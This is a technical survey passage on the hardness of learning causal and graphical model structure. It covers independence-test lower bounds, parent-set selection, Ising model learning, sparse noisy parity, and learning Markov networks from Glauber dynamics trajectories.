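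The proof of the lower bound starts with a clique of s variables, which has $2^s-s-1$ subsets that leave out at least two members. Suppose a learner has never run a test that fixes exactly the members of one such subset, W, with or without variables outside the clique. The clique's edges are undirected, so we can arrange its members in any order and still have a graph equivalent to the true one. One such order starts with a member u outside W, followed by the members of W, then another member v, then the rest. Deleting the arrow from u to v gives a graph that is not equivalent to the true one. The two disagree only about tests that fix exactly W within the clique, and the learner has run none of those, so it can't tell which graph is right.

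With s = 20, this means at least a million tests, and with s = 40, at least a trillion. The bound holds for every graph with a clique of that size, even if the distribution is faithful and the tests are perfect. It doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because the learner lacks information that more computing power would not supply. Even checking whether a proposed graph is correct takes this many tests. But the bound covers only learners that rely entirely on independence tests, so other kinds of access to the system could avoid it.

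Franquesa Monés and colleagues also compared the algorithms on simulated data. On random graphs with 50 variables, their algorithm was much faster than PC. It was more accurate than PC on dense graphs and less accurate on sparse ones. On simulated data for 100 genes, some of which had many neighbours, PC took too long to run.

### A known order

Franquesa Monés and colleagues point out that the main difficulty is learning which variables are ancestors of which. Suppose we know an order in which parents always come before their children. To find out whether X is a parent of a later variable Y, we fix all other variables before Y and test whether X and Y are still dependent. Each possible edge takes one test, so 100 variables need 4,950 tests.

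If X is not a parent of Y, the fixed variables include all of Y's parents, so the Markov condition guarantees that X and Y are independent. If X is a parent, we need faithfulness to guarantee that the test finds a dependence. A weaker condition called positivity is enough if we only want the smallest graph that fits the given order. Positivity requires every combination of values to have a probability above zero.

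Without either condition, the tests can fail. Suppose A and B are always equal, and C is a noisy copy of them. Once we fix B, A gives no further information about C, and vice versa. The tests would therefore reject both edges and leave C with no parents. This is a concern for neural networks, which provide an order but whose nodes are deterministic functions of their inputs.

The tests are also hard to do on real data. For the last of 100 binary variables, each test fixes 98 other variables, which have about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations of values. In practice, people usually score small sets of parents instead. A known order helps here too. Parents chosen from earlier variables can't create a cycle, so we can choose each variable's parents separately. But the i-th variable still has $2^{i-1}$ possible parent sets, as *A Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for MDL Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) notes.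 If we allow at most k parents, the number of sets grows only as $n^k$. For the last of 100 variables, a limit of five parents leaves about 75 million sets.

Without such a limit, choosing the parents of even a single variable seems to be hard. Koivisto (2006), in *Parent Assignment Is Hard for the MDL, AIC, and NML Costs*, studied scores that add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly the parents predict the variable. For the MDL score with m records of binary variables, the cost of a set S of parents is

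$$2^{|S|-1}\log_2 m+\text{(bits needed to describe the variable, given its parents)}.$$

The penalty doubles with each extra parent, while the second term never exceeds m bits, so the best parent set has at most about log₂ m members. With a thousand records, that means at most ten parents, which still leaves about 17 trillion possible sets for the last of 100 variables.

Koivisto's proof uses the dominating set problem, which asks for a small set of nodes in a directed graph such that every other node has an arrow to a member of the set. Each node becomes both a possible parent and a record. In the record for node i, the entries for i and all the nodes it points to are 1, and the rest are 0. The variable whose parents we want is 0 in all these records and 1 in one last record, where every other entry is 0. A set of parents predicts the variable perfectly if their values in the last record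 differ from their values in every other record, which means that each of the other records must contain a 1 somewhere in the set. This is true exactly when the set is dominating. Copying the records many times makes the penalty for any mistake larger than the penalty for log₂ n parents.

So with a fast way to find the best parents, we could also quickly determine whether a graph with about n nodes has a dominating set of size log₂ n. This dominating set problem is probably not NP-hard, since trying every set takes only about $n^{\log n}$ steps, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Koivisto shows that even getting within any factor smaller than 2 of the lowest score is just as hard. For another score, NML, finding the best parents is NP-complete.

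### Limits on the possible links

Sometimes we know in advance that many pairs of variables have no direct link. The graph of the remaining possible links is called the superstructure, and its shape affects how hard it is to find the best network. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Exact Bayesian Structure Learning* (Ordyniak and Szeider, 2012) gives an algorithm for superstructures of low treewidth. The algorithm works through the graph in small overlapping groups of variables. For each group, it records which parents the members could have and which members would then be ancestors of others, along with the best score so far for the variables it has finished with. It needs no other details about the finished variables, because they can affect the rest of the graph only through the group.

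If each variable has at most δ possible parent sets and the superstructure has treewidth w, the running time grows as $\delta^{w+1}n$. With 100 variables and 50 possible parent sets for each, this is about 600 million for treewidth 3 but 5 × 10²⁰ for treewidth 10. Ordyniak and Szeider prove that the problem is W[1]-hard when treewidth is the parameter, so we can't expect to remove the treewidth from the exponent. Limiting the number of neighbours is also not enough on its own, since the problem is NP-hard even if no variable has more than four possible links. If both treewidth and the number of neighbours are limited, the problem can be solved in linear time.

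Korhonen and Parviainen limited the treewidth of the network being learned but not the treewidth of the superstructure. Any two variables could therefore still be linked, and the problem remained NP-hard.

Ganian and Korchemna found that counting edges is more useful than counting nodes. Even if every possible link includes at least one of a handful of variables, the problem is W[1]-hard with the number of those variables as the parameter. In the tractable case from the previous section, where deleting a few edges removes every loop from the superstructure, a fast preliminary step shrinks the problem to a number of variables proportional to the number of deleted edges. A superstructure with many separate loops needs many deletions, so Ganian and Korchemna also give an algorithm for the case where only a few deletions are needed around any one variable.

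Learning is also easier when the score is additive, meaning that the value of a set of parents is the sum of the values of its members. Ganian and Korchemna prove that the problem is then fixed-parameter tractable with treewidth alone as the parameter. But an additive score can't capture parents that are informative only in combination, such as the three coins whose parity determines a fourth variable.

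Learners that use independence tests need different limits. Ganian and colleagues show that low treewidth of the superstructure does not give these learners a fixed-parameter algorithm. Limiting the number of edge-disjoint paths between any two variables does help, because a small set of variables is then always enough to separate two variables that have no direct link.

### Solvers in practice

Kitson and colleagues describe 74 algorithms for learning Bayesian networks. Some are exact, meaning that they always find a graph with the highest possible score, and one group of these uses dynamic programming. Every acyclic graph has at least one variable with no children. If v is such a variable in the best network on a set S, then removing v must leave the best network on the rest, so

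$$\text{best}(S)=\max_{v\in S}\big[\text{best}(S\setminus\{v\})+\text{best parents of }v\text{ within }S\setminus\{v\}\big].$$

The algorithm solves this for every subset, starting with the smallest. This is much faster than trying every graph, but 30 variables have about a billion subsets, and each extra variable doubles that number.

Integer programming is another exact approach, and *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) is a recent example. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each possible parent set and a constraint that selects one set per node. It also assigns each node a number that must increase along every arrow, which rules out cycles. A general-purpose solver then searches for the best combination of parent sets. In 2013, Claassen and colleagues wrote that exact methods could handle about 30 variables, or up to 60 for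 sparse graphs.

Larger problems usually call for heuristics. Greedy equivalence search starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score, then removes edges in the same way. At each step it considers a class of Markov equivalent graphs rather than a single graph. Chickering proved in 2002 that, with unlimited data, it finds the right class if the distribution is faithful to some graph on the observed variables. The distributions in the LEARN proof are not faithful in this way, so the two results are compatible.

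Other heuristics search for a good order of the variables. Given an order and a limit on the number of parents, finding the best graph is easy, so a program can try an order, swap two neighbouring variables and keep the change if the score improves. After each swap, it only has to choose parents again for those two variables. Ganian and Korchemna mention heuristics that handle thousands of variables by approximating the score of a large parent set from the scores of its parts.

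Heuristics usually come with no guarantee on finite data. One exception is a greedy method by Ziegler, described by Harviainen and colleagues, that repeatedly adds the highest-scoring parent set that doesn't create a cycle. With at most k parents per variable, it achieves at least 1/k of the best possible improvement over a graph with no edges.

NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the search into a continuous optimisation problem. It fits a matrix W in which each entry is the strength of one possible arrow, and requires that

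$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(e^{W\circ W}\big)-n=0,$$

where $W\circ W$ contains the squares of the entries. The left-hand side adds up all the walks that return to their starting point, so it is zero exactly when the graph has no directed cycles. Standard gradient methods can then adjust all the arrows at once. This doesn't make the problem easy, however, because the method can stop at a solution that is only better than those nearby.

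NOTEARS also depends on the units of measurement. In 2021, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed that variables further along the arrows tend to have higher variance in the simulated data often used to test such methods. Sorting the variables by variance and then fitting each one's parents worked about as well as NOTEARS, and NOTEARS did much worse once they rescaled the variables to have the same variance. Its early results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on real data, where the units are often arbitrary.

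### Tests that sometimes err

Independence tests on real data sometimes give wrong answers. *Learning Bayesian and Markov Networks with an Unreliable Oracle* (Harviainen, Parviainen and Sharma, 2026) studies how many errors a learner can tolerate if it can run every possible test. For some very sparse Bayesian networks, the learner cannot tolerate even one error.

In the lung cancer network, for example, the five variables allow 80 different tests. Adding an arrow from smoking to pollution changes only one answer, the one for smoking and pollution with nothing fixed. When cancer or either of its effects is fixed, the two causes are dependent with or without the arrow. A single wrong answer could therefore lead us to the wrong graph, and the other 79 tests would not reveal the mistake.

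A learner can reliably correct one wrong test result only if the true graph differs from every non-equivalent graph on at least three tests. Harviainen, Parviainen and Sharma checked all the equivalence classes on five variables. Classes with four edges differ from the closest other class on 3.8 tests on average, but for every class with eight or more edges, some other class differs on only one test.

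Errors can also make learning slower. Suppose we know that the true graph is one of two candidates that predict different results for only one test, and that at most one test result is wrong. We run that test, and the result favours the first candidate. If we then find an error in another test, we know that this result was right. Otherwise, either candidate could still be correct. The error might be in the very last test we run, so in the worst case we need every possible test, about 50 million for 20 variables, to find out whether we can identify the true graph. This argument assumes that errors occur in the most unhelpful places. Real errors needn't, though they also tend not to be independent of one another.

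Markov networks can be far more robust to wrong test results. If a set of variables separates two others in an undirected graph, so does any larger set that contains it, so the absence of an edge affects many tests. When 20 variables form a chain, a learner can identify the Markov network even if up to 131,071 test results are wrong. But that is only about 0.26% of all the tests, and statistical tests on real data often have much higher error rates.

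## Markov networks and the noisy parity barrier

Markov networks are easier to learn than Bayesian networks in one respect. Their edges have no direction, so they can't form a forbidden cycle, and we can look for each variable's neighbours separately. These separate choices can conflict if we limit the whole graph, for example by bounding its treewidth. *Structural perspective on constraint-based learning of Markov networks* (Korhonen, Fomin and Parviainen, 2024) reports that finding the best Markov network is NP-hard for any treewidth bound above 1. Without such a limit, the difficulty depends mostly on how many variables take part in a single interaction.

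### The Ising model

In an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets, variables interact only in pairs. Each variable is either +1 or −1, and the probability of a combination of values z is

$$P(z)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}z_iz_j+\sum_i\theta_iz_i\Big),$$

where ∝ means that we scale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A positive weight $A_{ij}$ makes variables i and j tend to agree, and a negative weight makes them tend to disagree. The graph has an edge wherever the weight is not zero. The number $\theta_i$ pushes variable i towards one of its two values. If two variables share an edge of weight 0.5 and nothing else acts on them, they agree 73% of the time.

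The degree d of the model is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has. Klivans and Meka (2017), in *Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights*, also define its width,

$$\lambda=\max_i\Big(\sum_j|A_{ij}|+|\theta_i|\Big),$$

which is the greatest total influence on any one variable. A variable with 100 neighbours and a weight of 0.01 for each has a high degree but contributes a width of only 1. A large width can make learning slow because a variable under strong influence almost never deviates. With a total influence of 5, it may go against its neighbours only once in about 22,000 samples, and those rare samples are the ones that show which neighbours matter.

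### Finding each variable's neighbours

The simplest method tries every possible set of up to d neighbours for each variable, which takes about $n^{d+2}$ steps. Joining the pairs with the strongest correlations is quicker, but it can miss edges because two variables that share an edge can be uncorrelated. Suppose A and B each share an edge of weight 0.5 with C, and share an edge of weight about −0.217 with each other. Their edges with C make them tend to agree, and their own edge makes them tend to disagree. The two effects cancel, so A and B agree exactly half the time, as they would if they were independent.

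In 2015, Guy Bresler proved that cancellation can't hide all of a variable's neighbours at once. If we fix any set of variables that leaves out at least one neighbour of A, some variable outside the set still has a noticeable dependence on A. In the example, C depends on A before we fix anything, and B depends on A once we fix C. Bresler's algorithm repeatedly adds the most informative variable to a set of candidate neighbours, then removes the false ones. It takes about n² steps for each sample, but the number of samples grows doubly exponentially with the degree d. Hamilton, Koehler and Moitra (2017) explain in *Information Theoretic Properties of Markov Random Fields, and their Algorithmic Applications* that this is because the set of candidates can be exponentially large in d, and the algorithm needs enough data to estimate dependences with all of them fixed.

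Later algorithms need fewer samples because they use regression, which predicts each variable from all the others. In an Ising model,

$$P(z_i=1\mid\text{the rest})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2\sum_jA_{ij}z_j-2\theta_i\big)},$$

so the weights that best predict variable i are the weights of its edges. Marc Vuffray and colleagues introduced one such method, interaction screening, in 2016. Jayakumar, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally sufficient statistics for Ising models*, give the quantity that it minimises for each variable u, averaged over the samples:

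$$\exp\!\Big(-z_u\big(\theta_u+\sum_{v\neq u}\theta_{uv}z_v\big)\Big).$$

At the true weights, this factor cancels the part of P(z) that contains $z_u$. After we reweight the samples by it, $z_u$ behaves like a fair coin flip independent of the other variables, and no small change to the weights reduces the average. The average is also convex in the weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a worse solution.

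Klivans and Meka's algorithm works like a weighted vote. To find the neighbours of u, it gives every other variable two candidates, one that votes for u to have the same value and one that votes for the opposite value. All candidates start with equal weight. After each sample, the algorithm lowers the weights of candidates that voted wrongly relative to those that voted correctly, and the weights of variables that are not neighbours of u soon fall towards zero. If no edge is weaker than α, the algorithm finds the whole graph with probability at least 1 − ρ from

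$$N=\frac{e^{O(\lambda)}}{\alpha^4}\,\log\frac{n}{\rho\alpha}$$

samples, in about n²N steps. Going from 100 variables to 10,000 at most doubles the number of samples, but halving α multiplies it by at least 16. The algorithm does not require faithfulness, which the example with A, B and C violates.

The exponential dependence on width is unavoidable in general. Klivans and Meka cite a proof by Santhanam and Wainwright that some Ising models require a number of samples exponential in λ even if the learner knows the weights and only has to find the edges. But many models with a large width are easier to learn. *Learning the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model Even at Low Temperature* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2024) studies a model in which every pair of variables interacts with a random weight. Its width grows as √n, so the general bound is exponential in √n, but the paper proves that the same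 algorithm learns the weights from a polynomial number of samples unless the interactions are very strong. The many random influences on a variable mostly cancel, so their total is usually far below the width.

Strong interactions can make the structure easier to learn. In the hard-core model, each variable is on or off, and two neighbours are never both on. A single sample in which two variables are both on therefore rules out an edge between them, and checking every pair of the n variables takes only about n² steps per sample.

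### Interactions among many variables

A Markov network of order t can include interactions among up to t variables, and its graph joins every pair of variables that take part in the same interaction. An Ising model has order 2. Klivans and Meka extend their algorithm to higher orders by treating products of variables as additional inputs to the regression. The number of samples still grows only as log n, but the running time grows as $n^{O(t)}$. Hamilton and colleagues independently found an algorithm with a similar running time. It extends Bresler's method by searching for informative sets of up to t − 1 variables, since a single variable may no longer be informative.

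A parity shows why larger sets are necessary. When variables take the values +1 and −1, the product of five of them is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. Take six variables and a single interaction,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_5,y)\propto\exp(1.1\,y\,x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5).$$

Here y equals the product 90% of the time. But any five of the six variables behave exactly like independent coin flips, because we can't work out the product without every factor. A correlation between two variables, a regression on single variables and a test that fixes up to three variables therefore all detect no dependence, even though the graph has an edge between every pair of the six.

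Suppose that these six variables are hidden among many others that are independent coin flips. Finding them is an instance of sparse parity with noise. In this problem, each sample consists of n random bits and a label that usually equals the parity of k of them, and the learner must find out which k. A learner for Markov networks of order k + 1 would solve this by outputting the neighbours of the label. Hamilton and colleagues point out that if this learner ran in time $n^{o(k)}$, with an exponent that grows more slowly than k, it would give the first algorithm that fast for sparse parity with noise.

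With n = 100 and k = 5, a brute-force search has to consider 75,287,520 sets of five bits. With 10% noise, about 100 samples are enough to recognise the right set. Its parity should match the label about 90 times, and the chance that even one wrong set matches 80 times or more is about 4%. But partly correct sets don't help to narrow the search, because a set with four of the five right bits matches the label half the time, the same as a set with none.

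A laptop can check 75 million sets quickly, so k = 5 is not a serious obstacle. With ten relevant bits among 1,000, though, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to check. Around 300 samples would still be enough to recognise the right one, so the difficulty is almost entirely computational.

The hardness proofs for Bayesian networks rely on specially constructed instances, whereas sparse parity appears to be hard on random samples, whichever k bits are relevant. This is a conjecture that does not follow from P ≠ NP. The model is still unusual, because if the label also had an ordinary pairwise interaction with each relevant bit, simple correlations could reveal all of them. Whether trained neural networks contain anything like a pure parity is a separate question. The problem also changes if the learner can set the bits or watch the system change over time.

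### The best known algorithms for sparse parity

The fastest algorithms for a constant rate of noise split the parity into halves. Suppose the relevant bits are $x_1$ to $x_4$. Over many samples, $x_1x_2$ produces a random string of signs, and so does $y\,x_3x_4$, but the two strings agree in 90% of places. The algorithms therefore compute both kinds of string for every pair of bits and look for two strings that agree unusually often. For general k, they do the same with sets of k/2 bits.

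Finding one correlated pair among N random strings is called the light bulb problem. Comparing every pair takes about N² steps. Alman and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem*, describe how fast matrix multiplication reduces this to about $N^{2\omega/3}$, where ω is the smallest exponent for which a computer can multiply two m × m matrices in about $m^{\omega}$ steps. Since there are roughly $(n/k)^{k/2}$ strings, the total time for sparse parity is about

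$$(n/k)^{\omega k/3},$$

which is the best known bound for constant noise according to Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*.

Until October 2026, the best bound on ω was about 2.371. OpenAI then proved that ω is at most 9/4. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives a version of the proof that works over every field, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) turns the result into an explicit algorithm. The new bound lowers the exponent for sparse parity from 0.79k to 0.75k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, this reduces the number of steps from about 6 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, ignoring constant factors.

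Faster matrix multiplication can't lower the exponent further. In November, OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Alman and Zhang show that other, faster operations can replace matrix multiplication in the light bulb problem, so the approach might still improve. But all this progress has only reduced the constant that multiplies k in the exponent. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) confirms that no known algorithm runs in time $n^{o(k)}$.

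Without noise, the problem would be easy. Each sample is a linear equation in bits, so slightly more than n samples would be enough to find the relevant bits by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. With 10% noise, only about one in 38,000 batches of 100 samples has no errors. Repeating the method until it works is feasible for 100 variables, but 1,000 variables would take more than 10⁴⁵ attempts.

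Chen and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by guessing that all the relevant bits lie in a random subset of the variables. If we choose 50 of the 100 variables, the guess is right about 3% of the time, but we need only 50 clean samples, so the expected number of attempts falls to about 7,000. At noise rate η, their algorithm takes about $(\eta n/k)^k$ steps, up to a constant factor in the base. It is faster than all earlier methods when η lies between $k/n$ and $\sqrt{k/n}$. For ten relevant bits among 1,000, that range is 1% to 10%.

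Chen and colleagues note that a much faster algorithm for sparse parity would also help to learn any function that depends on only k of its n inputs, because earlier work reduces that problem to sparse parity.

### A lower bound for statistical algorithms

The hardness of sparse parity is a conjecture, but we can prove a similar claim if we restrict the learner. *Structure learning of antiferromagnetic Ising models* (Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah, 2014) does this for statistical algorithms, which never see a sample directly. Such an algorithm chooses a yes-or-no question about a sample, such as whether $x_1x_2$ equals 1, and an oracle then draws a new sample and returns the answer for that sample. Bresler and colleagues prove that statistical algorithms need at least on the order of $n^{d/2}$ steps to learn general Markov networks with n variables and degree d. For n = 100 and d = 6, this is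 about a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

The proof considers one noisy parity for each set of d variables. Any two of these parities are uncorrelated relative to the uniform distribution, so a question that helps detect one is useless for almost all the others. Because there are so many parities, the algorithm has to ask a very large number of questions. Unlike the NP-hardness results, this bound does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

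Most common methods count as statistical algorithms or have versions that do. Bresler and colleagues mention Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores possible solutions at random, and semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation. The bound should also cover methods that use only averages over the samples, such as greedy searches based on estimated dependence. It does not cover Gaussian elimination, which combines whole samples into new equations.

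This exception matters because bounds for restricted classes of algorithms can be misleading for parity problems. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies a related problem in which each equation contains only k variables but the hidden solution may involve all of them. Simple algorithms based on Gaussian elimination solve some low-noise cases of this problem when samples are fairly scarce, even though the usual analysis based on low-degree polynomials predicts that such cases are hard at any level of noise. The result of Bresler and colleagues is therefore strong evidence about the methods people normally use to learn graphs, but weaker evidence about what an unrestricted algorithm could do.

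### Hidden variables

Bogdanov, Mossel and Vadhan proved in 2008 that learning can be hard when some variables are hidden, even if each variable has few neighbours. Suppose we get complete descriptions of two Markov networks, a promise that they produce very different distributions over the observed variables, and samples from one of them. We only have to decide which network produced the samples. No efficient algorithm can always do this unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, even though the task sounds much easier than finding an unknown graph. Under a stronger assumption, they also showed that the problem remains hard for distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. The difficulty therefore doesn't come only from distributions that are too hard to sample to arise in practice.

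A restricted Boltzmann machine is an Ising model in which every edge joins an observed variable to a hidden one. It contains only pairwise interactions, but hidden variables can create higher-order interactions among the observed ones. Suppose a hidden variable h has an edge of weight 1 to each of four observed variables. Adding up the two possibilities for h gives the factor

$$\sum_{h=\pm1}e^{h(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)}=2\cosh(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4).$$

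For the observed variables, this has the same effect as a weight of 0.41 between each pair and a four-way interaction of −0.25. Other hidden variables can cancel the pairwise weights and leave only the four-way interaction, which is a noisy parity.

In 2019, Bresler, Koehler and Moitra showed that restricted Boltzmann machines of bounded degree can reproduce any Markov network of bounded order. Learning them is therefore at least as hard as learning sparse parity with noise, even with only a constant number of hidden variables. They also gave an efficient greedy algorithm for the ferromagnetic case, in which no weight or bias is negative. All influences then act in the same direction and can't cancel, so two observed variables that share a hidden neighbour are always correlated. The algorithm learns the distribution of the observed variables as a Markov network, without reconstructing the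 hidden variables.

### Limited statistics and independence tests

Even when no variable is hidden, an experiment may provide only averages instead of complete samples. The averages of each variable and of each product of two variables determine an Ising model. But computing the model's weights from these averages is hard in general, whereas complete samples make learning easy.

Jayakumar and colleagues show that averages of products of up to $O(\lambda+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ variables are enough to learn every weight to within ε, in polynomial time if λ and ε are constants. Their algorithm uses interaction screening but replaces the exponential with a polynomial, which it can evaluate from these averages. For a width λ of 1 and an error ε of 0.1, the theorem requires products of up to 10 variables. With 100 variables there are about 19 trillion such products, so the guarantee is not practical,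 although in their experiments a polynomial of several times lower degree was enough. Nobody knows how large the products must be for efficient learning to be possible. For a noisy parity of k bits, the averages of all products of up to k variables are zero, so a learner needs products of at least k + 1 variables.

Conditional independence tests are another limited source of information. If the tests are always right, one test for each pair of variables, with all the others fixed, is enough to find the network's edges. As with a known order, though, tests that fix so many variables are impractical on real data, so Korhonen and colleagues ask how many variables a test has to fix. They assume faithfulness, which excludes noisy parities because the label and a relevant bit share an edge but are independent when nothing is fixed.

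The largest number of variables any test needs to fix is κ, the largest number of separate paths between any two variables. Separate paths share no variables except their endpoints, and a direct edge does not count. If two variables have κ separate paths between them and a test fixes fewer than κ variables, at least one path stays open, so the two variables are dependent whether or not they also share an edge. Some test must therefore fix at least κ variables. Korhonen and colleagues prove that no test needs to fix more than that, so $n^{\kappa+2}$ tests are enough, and the learner does not have to know κ in advance.

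This can be a large improvement over bounds based on the degree. In a Markov network where one variable has an edge to each of 99 others, κ is only 1, and finding the graph takes at most 490,050 tests. This is the same shape that makes PC so slow. The guarantee doesn't extend to Bayesian networks, because conditioning on a collider can open a path instead of blocking it.

Some Markov networks require $n^{\Omega(\kappa)}$ tests, meaning that the exponent is at least proportional to κ. One example arranges the variables in a line and joins each to several of the nearest variables on either side. If the treewidth w is much smaller than κ, about $n^w$ tests are enough, but some of those tests may have to fix as many as 2κ variables.

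## How observing change and intervening alter the difficulty

So far the learner has had only independent samples of the variables, or averages and test results that come from such samples. Many real systems offer better access. A biologist who wants to know how genes affect one another, for example, might have any of the following:

| Access | What the learner can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | See separate snapshots | Measure gene activity once in each of many cells |
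| A trajectory | Watch one system change | Measure the same cell again and again |
| Chosen inputs | Set the inputs and see the output | Change the nutrients and measure growth |
| Interventions on internal variables | Set any variable and see the effects | Switch individual genes on or off |

The order is only approximate, because how much someone can control doesn't determine how much they can see. Someone who watches a trajectory may see every variable without controlling any of them, and someone who can set every variable may see only a single result.

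### Noisy parity with chosen inputs

Sparse parity with noise is easy for a learner who can choose the inputs. In the earlier example with 100 bits, five of them relevant, and 10% noise, a learner with random samples had to search about 75 million sets.

Now suppose the learner can set the bits. It sets them all to +1 and reads the label, then flips only the first bit and reads the label again. Apart from noise, the label changes if and only if the first bit is relevant, whichever other bits are relevant. The learner can therefore test each bit separately, without having to guess the whole set of relevant bits.

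The learner can handle the noise by querying each setting 15 times and taking the majority label, which is wrong about once in 30,000 cases. With 101 settings, this takes 1,515 queries, and the chance of any mistake is about 0.3%. For ten relevant bits among 1,000, querying 1,001 settings 21 times each is enough, which takes 21,021 queries, compared with 2.6 × 10²³ sets to search.

Repeating a query helps only if the noise is fresh each time. If the same input always gets the same label, right or wrong, the learner can instead flip the bit in many different inputs. The labels before and after the flip then differ 82% of the time for a relevant bit and 18% for an irrelevant one.

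Some functions stay hard to learn even when the learner can choose the inputs. Suppose the output is 1 only when 20 bits match a secret combination. Flipping one bit almost never changes the output, and the learner may have to try about a million combinations.

### Watching a system change

A trajectory can help for a similar reason, even though the learner controls nothing. Glauber dynamics is a simple model of how a Markov network might change over time. At each step, a randomly chosen variable is resampled from its conditional distribution given the current values of all the others. Physicists use it to describe particles settling towards equilibrium, and economists use it to describe people reconsidering a choice based on what others are doing. Successive states differ in at most one variable, so we can compare how the system behaves before and after a small change.

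*Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2024) proves that this is enough to learn Markov networks with interactions among up to k variables. The algorithm needs about n log n updates and n² log n time. k affects the constants but not the exponent of n, whereas the algorithms for independent samples take time $n^{O(k)}$.

To find out whether variables i and j share an edge, the algorithm looks for short stretches in which i updates twice, then j updates, then i updates twice more. If none of i's other neighbours updates during the stretch, only j can change the probability that i draws +1. Call this probability p before j's update and p′ after it. If i and j are not neighbours, p and p′ are equal.

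Two draws are far too few to estimate p, but the algorithm only needs to know whether p and p′ ever differ. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 if the first and second draws of i are +1, and 0 otherwise, and define $Y_1'$ and $Y_2'$ in the same way for the two later draws. The algorithm computes

$$Z=Y_1Y_2-2\,Y_1Y_1'+Y_1'Y_2'$$

for each stretch and takes the average. The average product of two independent draws is the product of their probabilities, so Z averages roughly $p^2-2pp'+p'^2=(p-p')^2$. The middle term uses $Y_1$ because j's update may react to the second draw of i, but the first draw has been overwritten by then.

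In the six-variable parity from the previous section, y equals the product of $x_1$ to $x_5$ 90% of the time. When $x_1$ is redrawn, its value flips about 18% of the time. Each flip moves the probability of drawing +1 for y from 0.9 to 0.1 or back, so $(p-p')^2$ is 0.64. Z therefore averages 0.18 × 0.64, or about 0.115, while for a variable unrelated to y, Z averages zero. A few thousand clean stretches are enough to tell the two cases apart reliably.

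Squaring the difference is essential. An earlier method for Ising models, by Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah, checks whether i tends to follow j or oppose it. In a parity, y follows $x_1$ or opposes it depending on the other four variables, and the two cancel over time. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for tests using only one draw of i for each value of j. In an idealised version of the setting, they construct two networks with interactions among up to three variables. Only one has an edge between i and j, but any such test gives the same results for both.

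A suitable stretch occurs for each pair of variables about once every n updates, and each pair needs about log n such stretches. All pairs can use the same trajectory, so the total is about n log n updates.

### What the trajectory result assumes

The guarantee holds only if each variable has at most d neighbours and the total influence on it is at most λ. Each edge must also belong to an interaction of strength at least α that is not part of a larger interaction. The learner must observe every update, including those that leave a variable's value unchanged.

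The constants are polynomial in $d^k$, $e^{\lambda k}$ and 1/α. For the six-variable parity hidden among 100 variables, the formulas from the proof require about 10⁸⁸ updates to guarantee a 99% chance of success. Gaitonde and colleagues call their bounds "rather pessimistic", and their experiments support this. On a laptop, with up to 40 variables and less cautious settings, the algorithm found most of the relevant variables within 25 minutes in every trial with parities of three or five variables, and in at least 90% of trials with seven. Klivans and Meka's algorithm, which used independent samples, never succeeded with seven relevant variables among 25 or more. But a brute-force search would also have been feasible, because 40 variables have only about 19 million sets of seven.

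A trajectory also gives information that independent samples lack. If we hide one variable of the six-variable parity, the other five look exactly like independent coin flips, so we can't learn that they interact even from unlimited independent samples. The trajectory test still works, because it uses only the updates of i and j, and the hidden variable usually stays fixed during a short stretch. The algorithm therefore recovers all the edges between observed variables, but it doesn't identify the hidden variables.

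For some networks, no efficient process can generate independent samples unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, so we shouldn't expect to find such samples in nature. Learning from a trajectory of the network's changing state doesn't require them. The trajectory can start from any state and doesn't have to reach equilibrium.

The least realistic of these assumptions is that we see every update. If a variable stays at +1, we usually can't tell whether it has redrawn the same value or hasn't updated at all. If it keeps its value in nine out of ten updates, we see only the tenth that change it, and those are a biased sample. *Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithm that uses only the visible changes. It runs in time proportional to n² log n times a polynomial in d,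 and also works for some other kinds of dynamics. However, it covers only Ising models, which were already easy to learn from independent samples. The algorithm for noisy parities still needs a record of the updates that leave a variable unchanged.

### Gaussian models

Trajectories may also help with Gaussian graphical models, which are Markov networks of continuous variables with a joint normal distribution. About $d\log n/\alpha^2$ independent samples are enough to find the graph, where α is now the normalised strength of the weakest edge. The method that achieves this tries sets of neighbours exhaustively and takes time $n^{\Omega(d)}$. No known polynomial-time algorithm needs so few samples in general.

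Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for trajectories. If each variable updates once per unit of time on average, the required length is proportional to

$$\frac{d^3\log(n/\delta)}{\alpha^5},$$

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The length doesn't depend on the mixing time, which is how long the system takes to approach its final distribution and can be arbitrarily long. But Shen and colleagues say that the constants are too large for practical use and probably can't be made much smaller.

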